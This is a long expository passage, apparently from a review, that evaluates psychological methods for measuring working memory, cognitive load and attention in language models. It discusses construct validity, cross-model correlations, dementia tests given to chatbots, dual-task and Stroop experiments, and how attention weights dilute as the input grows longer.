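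A model can also copy a human pattern. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the complete digit span results of five people, and its digit span scores became more like human scores. Giving it human results from a word recognition test, which also measures working memory, had little or no effect on its digit span. If the examples had induced a general human-like limit, they should have affected both tests.

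Training data may contain similar examples, including descriptions of famous experiments. Cao and colleagues tested for false memories with word lists from a well-known 1995 paper, so GPT-4.1 may have seen both the lists and the mistake people usually make with them. For the longer fan test, the researchers avoided this problem by generating new names for the objects and locations.

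## See whether different measures agree

A model can reproduce a human error pattern on one test for reasons unrelated to memory. But if working memory is a capacity that many tasks draw on, it should affect results on more than one test. A model with little working memory should struggle with n-back, complex span tasks and running totals, but not necessarily with tasks that demand little memory. Psychologists call the search for such evidence *construct validation*. They developed it because a person's score on a single test can also reflect something other than the ability the test is meant to measure.

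Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to check a test of something that has no agreed measure. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety is then the better explanation, because a test of ambition should show a different pattern of correlations.

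Cronbach and Meehl called the set of laws that link a construct to other constructs and to observations its *nomological network*. For human working memory, the network includes the correlations of complex span scores with reasoning and reading comprehension. Someone who claims that a test measures a construct has to give up the claim if the network's predictions keep failing. A single failure is harder to interpret, because when two tests that should agree do not, either test may be flawed or the idea of the construct may be wrong.

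They also argue that if coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test but does not improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intelligence. The same reasoning applies to the worked examples that raised Llama 3.1 70B's scores at 10-back. If such examples improve scores on n-back but on no other memory task, the n-back score depends heavily on familiarity with n-back.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

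Different tests of the same capacity should agree, but agreement alone does not show that they measure that capacity. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) required both this agreement, called *convergent validity*, and weaker agreement with tests of other capacities, called *discriminant validity*.

The second requirement matters because a test score depends on both the capacity being tested and the method used to test it, and the method can have the larger effect. In a 1937 study of animals, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box. The wheel scores evidently depended more on the wheel than on which drive the experimenter wanted to measure.

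The table below uses invented figures to show what researchers would hope to find if they tested many language models for working memory and inhibition, using both letters and grids for each.

| Invented correlations | Memory, letters | Memory, grids | Inhibition, letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, grids | **0.60** | | |
| Inhibition, letters | 0.35 | 0.20 | |
| Inhibition, grids | 0.20 | 0.35 | **0.55** |

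The figures in bold are correlations between two tests of the same capacity. They should be clearly above zero and higher than the 0.20 between tests that share neither capacity nor material. Ideally, they should also be higher than the 0.35 between tests that share only the material. If that 0.35 were 0.70, the tests would mainly measure how well a model handles letters or grids. If all six correlations were 0.60, the tests would agree, but the data would give no reason to call what they measure "working memory" rather than "general ability".

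A test of social intelligence failed in roughly this way in the 1930s. Its section on sense of humour correlated at 0.48 with the comprehension section of an ordinary test of mental alertness, but at only about 0.30 with two other sections of the social intelligence test. The test gave psychologists no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

Psychologists still use and refine this method, most recently in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. But in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few of them quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Even if psychologists have used a test for years, it may not measure what its name suggests in people, let alone in language models.

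### Seven tests on six models

De Langis and colleagues made the fullest attempt to compare different measures of working memory in language models. They gave five memory tasks to six open models from 2024, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. They also tested two other executive functions, using a flanker task and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. In the flanker task, the model gave one response if the middle letter of a row was X or C and another if it was V or B. In the card sorting task, a participant uses feedback to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning.

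To reduce the influence of any one wording, the researchers wrote thirty versions of the prompts. The lowest and highest scores among the six models were as follows:

| Task | Models | People (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits forwards | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
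| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Flanker, conflicting letters | about 40–60% | 95% |
| Card sorting, instructions as for people | 12–32% | 77% |

This would be a strange profile for a person. In the norms that de Langis and colleagues used, people can reverse 5.4 digits on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Llama 3.1 70B reversed 15 digits, more than six standard deviations above that average, 83% of the time. But it was only slightly better than people at 3-back, and much worse than them at sorting cards. If a single human-like capacity limited performance on all these tasks, a model that could reverse 15 digits should have done well on the others too.

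The models' ranking also changed from task to task. Qwen2 7B scored best on 3-back and worst on reading span, and it never reversed 15 digits correctly. Which of the six models appears to have the largest working memory therefore depends on the test.

De Langis and colleagues conclude that these models have a large memory capacity but weak control over how they use it. They note that scores drop when a model must reverse, update or process the material. But in all the span tasks, the items to recall stay in the input, so high spans are not evidence of large storage.

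The evidence for weak control has problems too, because the control tasks also required other abilities. Rows in the flanker task contained 5 to 11 letters, and a person can see which one is in the middle, but a model may have to count. When all the letters call for the same response, any letter gives the right answer, so poor counting would lower the scores only when the letters conflict. One model's reasoning trace included a question about whether the "middle" letter might be the third in the sequence. With reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 47% to 91% on conflicting rows, which could reflect better counting as well as better control.

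In the card sorting task, a participant who picked one of the three rules at random each time would be right on a third of the cards. Five of the six models scored between 30% and 32%, so they had hardly learned the rules. People who do badly at this task often keep using a rule after it has changed. The models seldom made this error because they had not settled on a rule in the first place, so their scores are weak evidence about how well they can switch. Hints about strategy helped some models, but the best result was only 52%, and reasoning helped little or not at all.

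Newer models do much better at card sorting. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a version of the task. The best ones matched or exceeded people when the cards were presented as text. Poor card sorting was a weakness of the small and medium-sized models of 2024, so it shouldn't be treated as a lasting property of language models.

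Haznitrama and colleagues also used a spatial search task, much like the chimpanzees' search for food in boxes. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 on average when they had to remember their earlier moves, and 0.98 when they could see them. Several models scored close to zero on a hard version with images, although they had the full history of moves. The researchers infer that people have trouble holding information, while models have trouble manipulating it. However, GPT-5's score in one condition rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the image came with text that added no new information. Trouble reading the image would explain that improvement at least as well as trouble manipulating information.

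### What six models can show

To find out whether one capacity affects several tests, researchers need to check whether the models that do well on one test also do well on the others. Comparing average scores with human norms doesn't show this. Models may score above humans on average on one test and below them on another, even if the same models do best on both.

De Langis and colleagues do not report correlations between their tasks, but their published scores are enough to calculate some. The six correlations among 3-back, backward span, operation span and reading span range from −0.72 to 0.63 and average about zero. Even operation span and reading span, which differ mainly in whether the participant checks sums or sentences, correlate at −0.28.

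These figures are very little evidence against a single capacity. With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The correlation of −0.72 between reading span and 3-back shrinks to −0.14 without Qwen2 7B. Operation span scores all fall between 92% and 99%, so small chance differences could change the order of the models. The one significant correlation across models that de Langis and colleagues report, 0.82 between a model's size and its average span score, is compatible with a true value anywhere from nearly zero to 0.98.

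The six models are also not independent, because two models from one family usually share much of their design and training data. The sample is therefore in some ways closer to three models than to six. Völter and colleagues could not find a clear structure in the test scores of 55 chimpanzees, and even with 39 models, the study of first and latest values estimated a correlation of 0.21 with wide uncertainty.

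### Model size can make any two tests agree

Testing more models would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but larger models, which developers usually also train on more data, would still tend to do better at almost everything. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. This factor may largely reflect how big the models are and how much training they had, rather than a machine counterpart of general intelligence.

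Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age, and the correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age. Researchers can make a similar correction for model size with a *partial correlation*, which estimates how strongly two tests would correlate among models of equal size:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛ × r₂ₛ) / √[(1 − r₁ₛ²) × (1 − r₂ₛ²)]

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with size. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that 3-back and reading span correlate at 0.70 across a large set of models. That would be impressive agreement by the standards of human research. But suppose that size correlates at 0.80 with 3-back and 0.85 with reading span. Size alone would then produce a correlation of 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, and the partial correlation is

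(0.70 − 0.68) / √(0.36 × 0.2775) = 0.02 / 0.316 ≈ 0.06

Nearly all the agreement has disappeared, so these two tests would provide almost no evidence of a shared memory capacity beyond the fact that bigger models do better at both.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found this problem in results from a public leaderboard of open models. The usual factor analysis, borrowed from research on people, yielded a dominant factor that appears to stand in for model size. Human populations have nothing comparable, so the standard methods don't account for it.

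Removing the effect of size can also hide a real shared capacity. A larger model may do better at both tests because it has more working memory, just as older children remember more. A partial correlation near zero therefore does not rule out a shared capacity, but it does mean that the correlation between the tests is no longer evidence for one. Kearns's solution is a statistical model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores, and which allows for measurement error. It fitted the leaderboard data better than ordinary factor analysis by measures that penalise complexity, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods based on size and performance alone.

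Researchers also need to know a model's size to correct for it, and companies often do not publish it. Even among models of equal size, a newer one may do better at everything because its developers had better data. To avoid relying on differences between models, researchers could apply the coaching test to a single model, training it on n-back and then checking whether it improves at complex spans and running totals while its general knowledge stays the same.

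Scores on different tests tend to agree, which makes it hard to show that each test measures a distinct capacity (discriminant validity). Haznitrama and colleagues compared their tests with benchmarks that should make similar demands. Scores on spatial search correlated at 0.43 with scores on answering questions about long texts, and scores on card sorting correlated at 0.24 with scores on a benchmark for switching between tasks. With ten models, neither correlation was significant. The average of all their tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven general benchmarks. Averages are more reliable than single tests, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but these results don't support the idea that spatial search and card sorting measure distinct capacities.

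Scores on visual reasoning puzzles correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract reasoning, but at only 0.09 with the general average. This is the pattern a measure of a specific ability should show, but the 0.87 figure comes from just six models, so it needs repeating with many more. Any new measure, including a score for cognitive load, should predict what it is supposed to predict better than a plain measure of general ability does.

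### Human abilities as a template

Researchers who look for working memory in language models usually assume that the models' abilities divide up as human abilities do. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) examines this assumption. The most widely accepted classification of human abilities has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory capacity in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Freiesleben accepts that this classification may not fit language models but recommends starting from it. His reason is that readers will interpret a word such as "reasoning" as they do for people, so its technical meaning should begin close to the ordinary one.

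The human map is a reasonable hypothesis to test, but there is less reason to expect it to be right for models. It describes how abilities vary together across people, who share a body plan and differ in their genes and upbringing, whereas models differ because companies chose different data, sizes and training methods. If one company trains its models heavily on both long documents and arithmetic, and another neglects both, the two skills will correlate across models even if they share no mechanism within any model. Similarly, French and chemistry marks may correlate across pupils because some schools teach both subjects well. The pattern among models could also change within a year if companies train the next generation differently.

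Even in people, a factor describes differences between individuals, not a part of any one person's mind. How much this matters depends on one's view of what makes a test valid. On a strict view associated with the psychologist Borsboom, a test is valid only if the capacity exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models at present, because the behaviours that researchers have traced to a model's internal parts are mostly narrow ones, such as addition. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach, in which a capacity gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations with other capacities and test scores. He also points out that it is much easier to give many tests to the same model than to the same person.

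His approach works well for a pattern claim. If, among models of similar size, a dozen memory tests agreed with one another but not with tests of other things, "working memory" would be a useful summary of the results. A role claim needs the kind of causal evidence that Borsboom demands, which correlations between scores cannot provide, however many models researchers test.

### A dementia test for chatbots

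The norms that come with many human tests are even easier to misuse than the tests themselves. In *Age against the machine*, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test that doctors use to screen patients for early signs of dementia. A score of 26 or more out of 30 generally counts as normal. ChatGPT 4o got 26, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 25, Gemini 1.5 got 22 and Gemini 1 got 16. Four of the five therefore scored in the range that would suggest mild cognitive impairment in a person.

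All five models got full marks for digit span. ChatGPT 4 and Claude lost points only on drawing and on saying where they were. In one drawing task, the patient draws a line that alternates between numbers and letters in order. Claude described the right path in words but could not draw it, and got no credit. When asked where it was, Claude replied that this depended on where the user was. A patient who gives that answer may be disoriented, but the answer is fairly sensible for a program that runs in data centres. ChatGPT 4 and Claude would each have scored 27 and passed if they had received the two points for location.

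The two Gemini models had perfect digit spans but recalled none of five words after a delay. A neurologist would take that seriously in a patient, because doctors know what it tends to predict about health and daily life. Nobody has established those links for chatbots. The cut-off of 26 gets its meaning from such links in people, their nomological network, so it has no agreed meaning for a chatbot.

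Dayan and colleagues also reported that "older" chatbots did worse, as older patients do. But an older chatbot is one that was released earlier, and it was no better when it was new. To show decline, the researchers would have had to test the same model twice.

The paper was not entirely serious. It appeared in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, a medical journal that traditionally publishes light-hearted research at that time of year, and it states that the clinical terms were "solely" a metaphor. BMJ Group's press release (2024) nevertheless quoted its conclusion that neurologists might soon be treating AI patients, and Language Log's *Age against the machine* noted that several news outlets reported the findings with no apparent irony. One reader commented there that the press had presented a difference between models as a decline over time.

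In *Screening cognitive assessments (MMSE, CDT, MoCA) of eight large language models*, other researchers have since used the same kind of test in earnest, giving three dementia screening tests to models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Higher scores from newer models would show that they can do more of the tasks, but would be no better evidence of cognitive health than the earlier scores were of dementia.

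## Test claims of overload and limited attention

Researchers can test a claim of overload by varying the demands on a single model, which avoids confounding from differences in model size. A fall in accuracy is not enough to show overload, because extra text can also mislead the model, make the question harder to find or create more chances for error, all without the model reaching a capacity limit.

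### What overload predicts

In cognitive load theory, the difficulty of a problem and the difficulty of its presentation draw on the same working memory. A person with capacity to spare can take on a small extra demand at little cost. The same demand does serious harm if the main task already takes up nearly everything. Overload therefore predicts that a second demand costs more when the first is high, as in these invented figures for accuracy on a main problem:

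| Main problem | Alone | With a second task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 92% | 3 points |
| Hard | 80% | 55% | 25 points |

If the two tasks drew on separate resources, the second should do about the same harm in both rows. Percentage points exaggerate the difference between the rows, because scores near 100% change little even when errors become much more common. The odds of a right answer to the easy problem fall by about 40%, from 19:1 to 11.5:1. The same proportional cut would lower the hard problem's score from 80% to 71% without any shared limit, so only the further fall to 55% is evidence of one.

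The pattern should also appear whatever the second task is about. If remembering colour words disrupts a problem about colours but not one about prices, the likely cause is interference between similar material. Experimenters need a control with the same extra text but no extra task, and they need to score both tasks, since a model could maintain its performance on one at the expense of the other.

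### Saturation and budgets

*Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) measures load by counting tokens. It counts relevant tokens as intrinsic load and irrelevant tokens as extraneous load. "Context saturation" occurs when the total exceeds the model's working memory capacity. Under this measure, a hard problem stated in ten words has a lower intrinsic load than an easy one stated in fifty.

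To test the idea, Adapala mixed irrelevant passages into questions that required several steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 85% right without them, and 82%, 78% and 72% as the irrelevant share rose to 20%, 50% and 80%. In a useful control with neutral filler of matching length, it still got 82%. This result counts against the definition, which makes no distinction between filler tokens and distracting ones. The definition also implies a sharp drop once the total passes the limit, but accuracy declined gradually.

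None of the other four models showed a clear effect. GPT-4o's score fell from 65% to 55%, but the drop was not statistically significant, and many of its replies broke off before the answer. Two Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B scored 0% even without irrelevant text, so adding it could not lower their scores.

Adapala also proposed "attentional residue", a lingering effect of earlier irrelevant material. Putting all the irrelevant text first did not significantly lower Gemini's accuracy. Irrelevant text did more harm when it resembled the task (a correlation of 0.42), as one would expect if similar content interferes.

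In *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) equate a model's working memory with a limited "attention budget". Their evidence includes attention entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its attention weights over the input. It rose from 4.44 to 4.80 to 5.04 across three levels of arithmetic difficulty, with input length controlled. But a wider spread does not show that a budget is running out, because a harder sum may contain more numbers that matter, and a model that gave weight to all of them might still answer correctly.

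Shang and colleagues call the resemblance to human working memory functional rather than mechanistic, and use the theory mainly to design teams of models. As they expected, the teams helped most with demanding reasoning and did worse on simpler instruction-following tasks, where coordination overhead outweighed the gains. These results support using the theory as a design guide, but dividing up a hard problem can help for many reasons other than relieving a shortage of memory.

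### The same problems, presented differently

In the best-controlled test, Gupta and colleagues kept each problem and its answer fixed and changed only the presentation. They tested three Qwen3 models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, all open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each manipulation used 200 base problems from each of three families, which were maths, chains and analogies. The maths problems were short stories about gaining and losing objects. Each chain problem gave five statements, such as "Nogu becomes Yomubu", and the model had to connect the first item to the last. In each analogy problem, the model had to work out a rule for changing a code, such as adding an exclamation mark, and apply it to a new code.

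Most prompts also contained other problems of the same kind, which the model had to ignore. Average accuracy changed as follows:

| Change in presentation | Maths | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many other problems instead of none (49, or 19 for analogies) | 89.3 → 75.3% | 93.3 → 78.6% | 75.5 → 38.3% |
| Other problems more similar to the target | 87.8 → 79.7% | 93.8 → 97.8% | 52.3 → 21.0% |
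| Second task: remember three words | 88.3 → 88.5% | 97.2 → 95.9% | 45.0 → 38.5% |
| Second task: count the word "the" | 88.3 → 82.2% | 97.2 → 94.8% | 45.0 → 40.8% |
| Second task: multiply 34 by 26 | 88.3 → 85.1% | 97.2 → 94.3% | 45.0 → 38.6% |
| Statements scrambled within each problem | 89.5 → 76.3% | 97.9 → 95.4% | 49.7 → 29.0% |
| Statements scrambled across problems | 89.5 → 55.1% | 97.9 → 83.7% | 49.7 → 18.5% |
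| A stated detail replaced by one to infer | 88.9 → 81.0% | 91.3 → 54.4% | 48.6 → 37.3% |

Presentation clearly affects accuracy, and not only through length, since scrambling adds no text. But more similar distractors lowered accuracy by 31 points in the analogies and raised it in the chains, which does not look like a single resource running out. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to content, because the other examples in the analogies suggest a competing rule, whereas in the chains the names in the question identify the right statements.

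The memory task told the model to silently remember TIGER, RED and JULY and report them at the end. The words stayed in the prompt, so the model did not have to hold them in memory. The average maths score did not change, but four models got worse by 1 to 6 points while Llama improved from 58.5% to 73.0%. Llama also improved when it had to do the multiplication. If the second task used up a limited resource, it should not have improved performance on the first, so the extra instructions probably changed how Llama approached the problem. The answer format left room for a brief explanation, and Llama may have used it to reason more carefully.

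Remembering the words lowered accuracy by 6.5 points in the analogies and only 1.3 in the chains. This resembles the predicted pattern, because the analogies were much harder for the models. But the odds of a right answer fell by about a quarter in the analogies and a third in the chains, so the proportional drop was no greater in the harder task. The two families also differ in many ways besides difficulty.

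Gupta and colleagues varied one kind of load at a time, so their results cannot show how two kinds interact. They acknowledge that real prompts combine several kinds, whose effects may reinforce or offset one another. For another purpose, they wrote easy and difficult versions of maths problems, and the five models averaged 85.0% on the easy versions and 68.1% on the difficult ones. Giving models both versions, each with and without a second task, would test the interaction if the second task were also scored. Gupta and colleagues scored only the target answer.

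Irrelevant material also lowers larger models' scores on real documents. In one test, Gupta and colleagues had models extract the answer to a legal question from a passage of a contract. They scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. With 49 passages from other contracts in the prompt, GPT-5 fell from 68.5 to 40.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 78.0 to 53.6. These drops are important in practice whether or not overload explains them.

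### A harder presentation or a harder problem?

The largest drop in the chains came from *underspecification*, in which the experimenters replaced an item's name with "the latter". This arguably makes the problem itself harder, because working out what "the latter" refers to adds a reasoning step to a task that consists of following steps. Gupta and colleagues count it as a change in presentation because the answer stays the same. In the analogies, they hid all but one of the example outputs, which arguably also makes the problem harder because it leaves less evidence for the rule.

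Scrambling is a borderline case. Labels still show where each statement belongs, but the model has to put the problem back together before solving it. Gupta and colleagues did not scramble or underspecify the real documents because they thought this would be hard to do without changing the task's difficulty. The same concern applies to their synthetic problems, although there they could make sure that the answer stayed the same.

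If researchers can choose the label after seeing the results, the theory can explain almost anything. Adapala cites critics who make this complaint about research on people. The test for a shared resource doesn't depend on the label, because both kinds of load are supposed to use the same working memory. Either can therefore serve as the first demand in the two-by-two table. The distinction matters more to someone writing prompts, who can fix a confusing presentation but may not be able to make the problem itself easier.

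### A load score from inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also built an *Extraneous Load Score* from a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. They summarised this activity in 30 numbers. These describe the size of the values in the running vectors, how evenly the activity is spread, how much it changes from layer to layer, and how closely the vectors for the background text resemble those for the question. For each model, they then trained a small neural network to give high-load versions of a problem a high score and low-load versions a low one.

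They tested the score on new problems by measuring how often a high-load prompt scored above a low-load one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. They also tested it on each type of load after leaving that type out of the training:

| Type of load | Load score | Load score, type left out of training | Prompt length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distractors | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
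| Similarity of distractors | 0.924 | 0.579 | 0.488 |
| Second task | 0.999 | 0.458 | 0.787 |
| Scrambling | 0.998 | 0.754 | 0.500 |
| Underspecification | 0.705 | 0.470 | 0.487 |

Gupta and colleagues trained the network to make the distinctions in the first column, so those results are less impressive than they look. Prompt length predicts the number of distractors just as well. Prompts with a second task begin with an extra instruction, which a network could detect without measuring load.

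If all five types of load used up one resource, a score trained on four of them should also detect the fifth. When each type was left out of training in turn, detection was close to chance for three of them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that no single direction in the model's internal activity captures every type. Adding four pairs of examples of the missing type to the training raised the average from 0.650 to 0.850, so the 30 numbers do contain useful information, but the network has to learn several of the types separately.

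The training labels also count chains with similar distractors as high-load prompts, although the models did better on those. The score hardly changed when the problems became harder, even though accuracy fell by 17 points in maths and 57 in the analogies. Gupta and colleagues regard this as a strength, because they wanted to measure presentation separately from difficulty. But a measure of overload should rise with both, since both are supposed to fill the same working memory.

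They also tried to improve answers by *steering*, or weakening the part of the internal activity that goes with a high score. Across 12 combinations of model, dataset and type of load, steering raised F1 by 0.42 points on average, while changing the activity in a random direction lowered it by 0.03. If the 12 results were independent, the average gain would be about three standard errors above zero, so it may well be real. But it is tiny compared with the extra contract passages' effect, which lowered the models' scores by 27 points on average. Only one of the 12 gains, 1.76 points, was more than twice its standard error, and the random change gained 1.33 points in the same setting.

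### Two tasks at once

*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) came closer to the two-by-two design. Emura and Sugawara inserted sums between the words of a sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender", and asked the model what the sentence meant. Half the sentences described plausible events, and half described implausible ones, such as a cocktail blending a bartender, which a reader who relies on common sense will get wrong. The model had to solve the sums in one condition and ignore them in another, so the inserted text was the same in both. Emura and Sugawara excluded trials where the model got the sums wrong, so a model could not do well by neglecting the arithmetic.

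In GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, solving the sums tended to reduce accuracy further on the implausible sentences, as overload predicts, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed near 100%. In GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, clutter alone generally reduced accuracy as much as clutter with arithmetic did, which suggests distraction rather than a shared limit.

When the 14 participants in the analysis also had to do the sums, their accuracy fell from 95% to 82% on plausible sentences and from 92% to 75% on implausible ones. The gap between the two sentence types widened from 3 to 7 percentage points, but the odds of a right answer fell to about a quarter of their former value for both. A larger study might find an interaction between plausibility and the added sums, but this one does not establish a firm human pattern to compare models against.

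*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested models on counting a long row of identical symbols while doing a second task. A model's counting capacity is the longest row it counts exactly most of the time. Claude Sonnet 5's capacity averaged 95 symbols when it only had to count. When it also had to follow a chain of pointers, its capacity fell to between 62 and 64 in all five runs, compared with averages of 88 and 85 in two control conditions. The chain therefore made little difference at 50 symbols but usually caused failure at 80, an interaction between the second task and row length that is expected under overload.

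The effect depended on the content of the second task, though. Applying a rule to a grid of digits left Sonnet 5's counting capacity at 84, about the same as in the controls. Combining the tasks may instead have reduced accuracy on the grid task, which Sonnet 5 got right only 65% of the time. In Gemini 3.7 Flash, the grid task lowered counting capacity by 19%, but not reliably more than a control of the same length did, and the pointer chain had no clear effect. Dai and Fan say their results are consistent with a shared resource but do not distinguish it from other interference between tasks.

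The replications also show that single runs can mislead. In one run, applying a rule to a single row of digits seemed to lower counting capacity by 36% in Gemini and 28% in Sonnet. Over five runs, it lowered capacity no more than the controls did in either model.

Some claims of dual-task interference lack a suitable baseline. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that o4-mini's accuracy on maths problems dropped from 93% to 27% when it also had to follow a formatting instruction, but the 93% is for single problems and the 27% is for linked sets of three. Isolating the instruction's effect would require comparing linked sets with and without it.

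### What would show a limit on attention

Showing that a model's selective attention failed takes more evidence than a failure to answer. The model should be able to report the target when nothing competes with it. Conflicting distractors should cause more errors than neutral ones of the same length, and the wrong answers should tend to come from the distractors. To show that attention is also limited, experimenters would have to find that an unrelated second task increases the number of errors the distractors cause.

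Psychologists also look for *conflict adaptation*, in which people handle a conflict better just after another conflict than after an easy trial, as *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains. According to some theories, this happens because the first conflict leads people to use more cognitive control, which is a scarce resource. A language model could show the same effect only if the earlier trial affected its input, so the experimenter would have to keep the trials in one conversation.

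Most conflict experiments on models use the *Stroop task*, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. People are slower and make more mistakes when the word and the ink disagree. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, found that leading models failed as the list of words grew longer. Digital Today reports that GPT-4o's accuracy was about 91% with five items, 57% with ten and 22% with twenty, while its accuracy at reading the words stayed high, so trouble reading them can't explain the decline. Lists of coloured patches would be a further check, because naming twenty colours in order may be hard for a model even without conflicting words.

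Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the design of transformers lacks executive control is too sweeping. In *CogBattery*, 54 open models did a text version of the task, with a written colour label in place of ink. Conflict reduced their accuracy from 92.6% to 55.5%, and people's from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models answered with the distracting word in 37.6% of conflict trials, compared with 4.2% for people, so many of their errors were the kind that a failure of selection would produce. But a limit built into every transformer should also affect large models, and in the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict reduced accuracy by only about four points more than in people, a difference that could be due to chance.

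The text version also removes much of what makes the task hard for people, who read words more automatically than they name colours. For a language model, the label and the distracting word are both text, and choosing between them mostly requires following the instruction. A model's tendency to use a word's familiar meaning is probably closer to the human reading habit. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tested this tendency by giving familiar words new meanings in the prompt. The old meaning interfered in 70% of observations when the conflict involved an opposite, and in 92% when the new meaning was arbitrary. A strong habit from training would produce this interference even if attention were unlimited.

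If the tests of control in *CogBattery* measured one limited ability, a model's scores on some of them should help predict its scores on the others. *CogBattery* grouped all 13 tasks by the ability each was meant to test, and used the groups to predict scores in new model families. The grouping did not reliably improve the predictions, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. A low score on one conflict test may have causes specific to that test, as in de Langis and colleagues' flanker task.

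Experiments with images avoid the problem of replacing ink with text, but the wording of the question still matters. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026), most of the six models did markedly worse when the word and its ink colour conflicted. The researchers asked a deliberately ambiguous question, "What color is the word in this image?" A model that answered with the colour the word names may have taken the question to be about the word's meaning, rather than failed to ignore the word. The size of the effect changed when the researchers made the question more specific.

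*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) covers a wider range of conflicts. Its benchmark has 4,410 tasks, including Stroop and flanker tests and pictures of objects with text written over them. The main finding is that more computation resolves conflicts. If a model can resolve a conflict by computing for longer, it already had the relevant information and needed more steps to use it.

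### Where the information is

Since 2023, researchers have used the phrase "lost in the middle" to describe how models use information less well when it is in the middle of a long input. A position effect alone does not show overload. Moving a fact from the beginning to the middle leaves the amount of text and the question unchanged, so the load is the same by any of the definitions above.

Papers still report the effect, but its size varies with the model and the test. Shang and colleagues described it as frequent when models have to combine many pieces of information. But GPT-4.1 showed no effect of position when Cao and colleagues tested it on short word lists, and Claude Opus 4.5 showed little bias towards early values in Chattaraj and Raj's test with streams of updates. Neither of these two tests used long documents, so the problem may remain, but it is unsafe to assume that a current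 model has the weakness reported in 2023.

Position can also distort a test of overload, because adding irrelevant text may push the relevant passage into the middle of the prompt. Gupta and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the target at the same relative position in every version of a prompt. Adapala's context saturation is supposed to occur wherever the relevant information is, but the irrelevant passages in that experiment also spread the relevant steps further apart. An experimenter can separate the effects of position and overload by putting the target at the beginning, middle and end, and checking whether the extra text harms performance by a similar amount in each place.

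## Look for the mechanism inside the model

When someone misses a match in the n-back task, their answers alone can't show whether they recalled the wrong letter or misused the right one. With an open language model, researchers can read the attention weights and running vectors on every trial, and change them to see whether the answer changes. They have used this to test two explanations of why models do worse as n rises.

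On the *precision account*, attention weights spread from the correct letter onto its neighbours. On the *interference account*, the weights are concentrated on the correct letter, but other letters corrupt the decision. The two accounts predict similar scores and many of the same errors.

### How longer texts dilute attention weights

The precision account has some simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose that a text has L positions, that the target's score is s + Δ, and that every other position has the score s. By the softmax formula, the target's weight is

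e^(s+Δ) / [e^(s+Δ) + (L − 1) × e^s]

Dividing the top and bottom by e^s gives

weight = e^Δ / (e^Δ + L − 1)

As L grows, the target's weight shrinks, even though its score is as far ahead of the others as before:

| Positions (L) | Target's weight if Δ = 5 | Δ needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |

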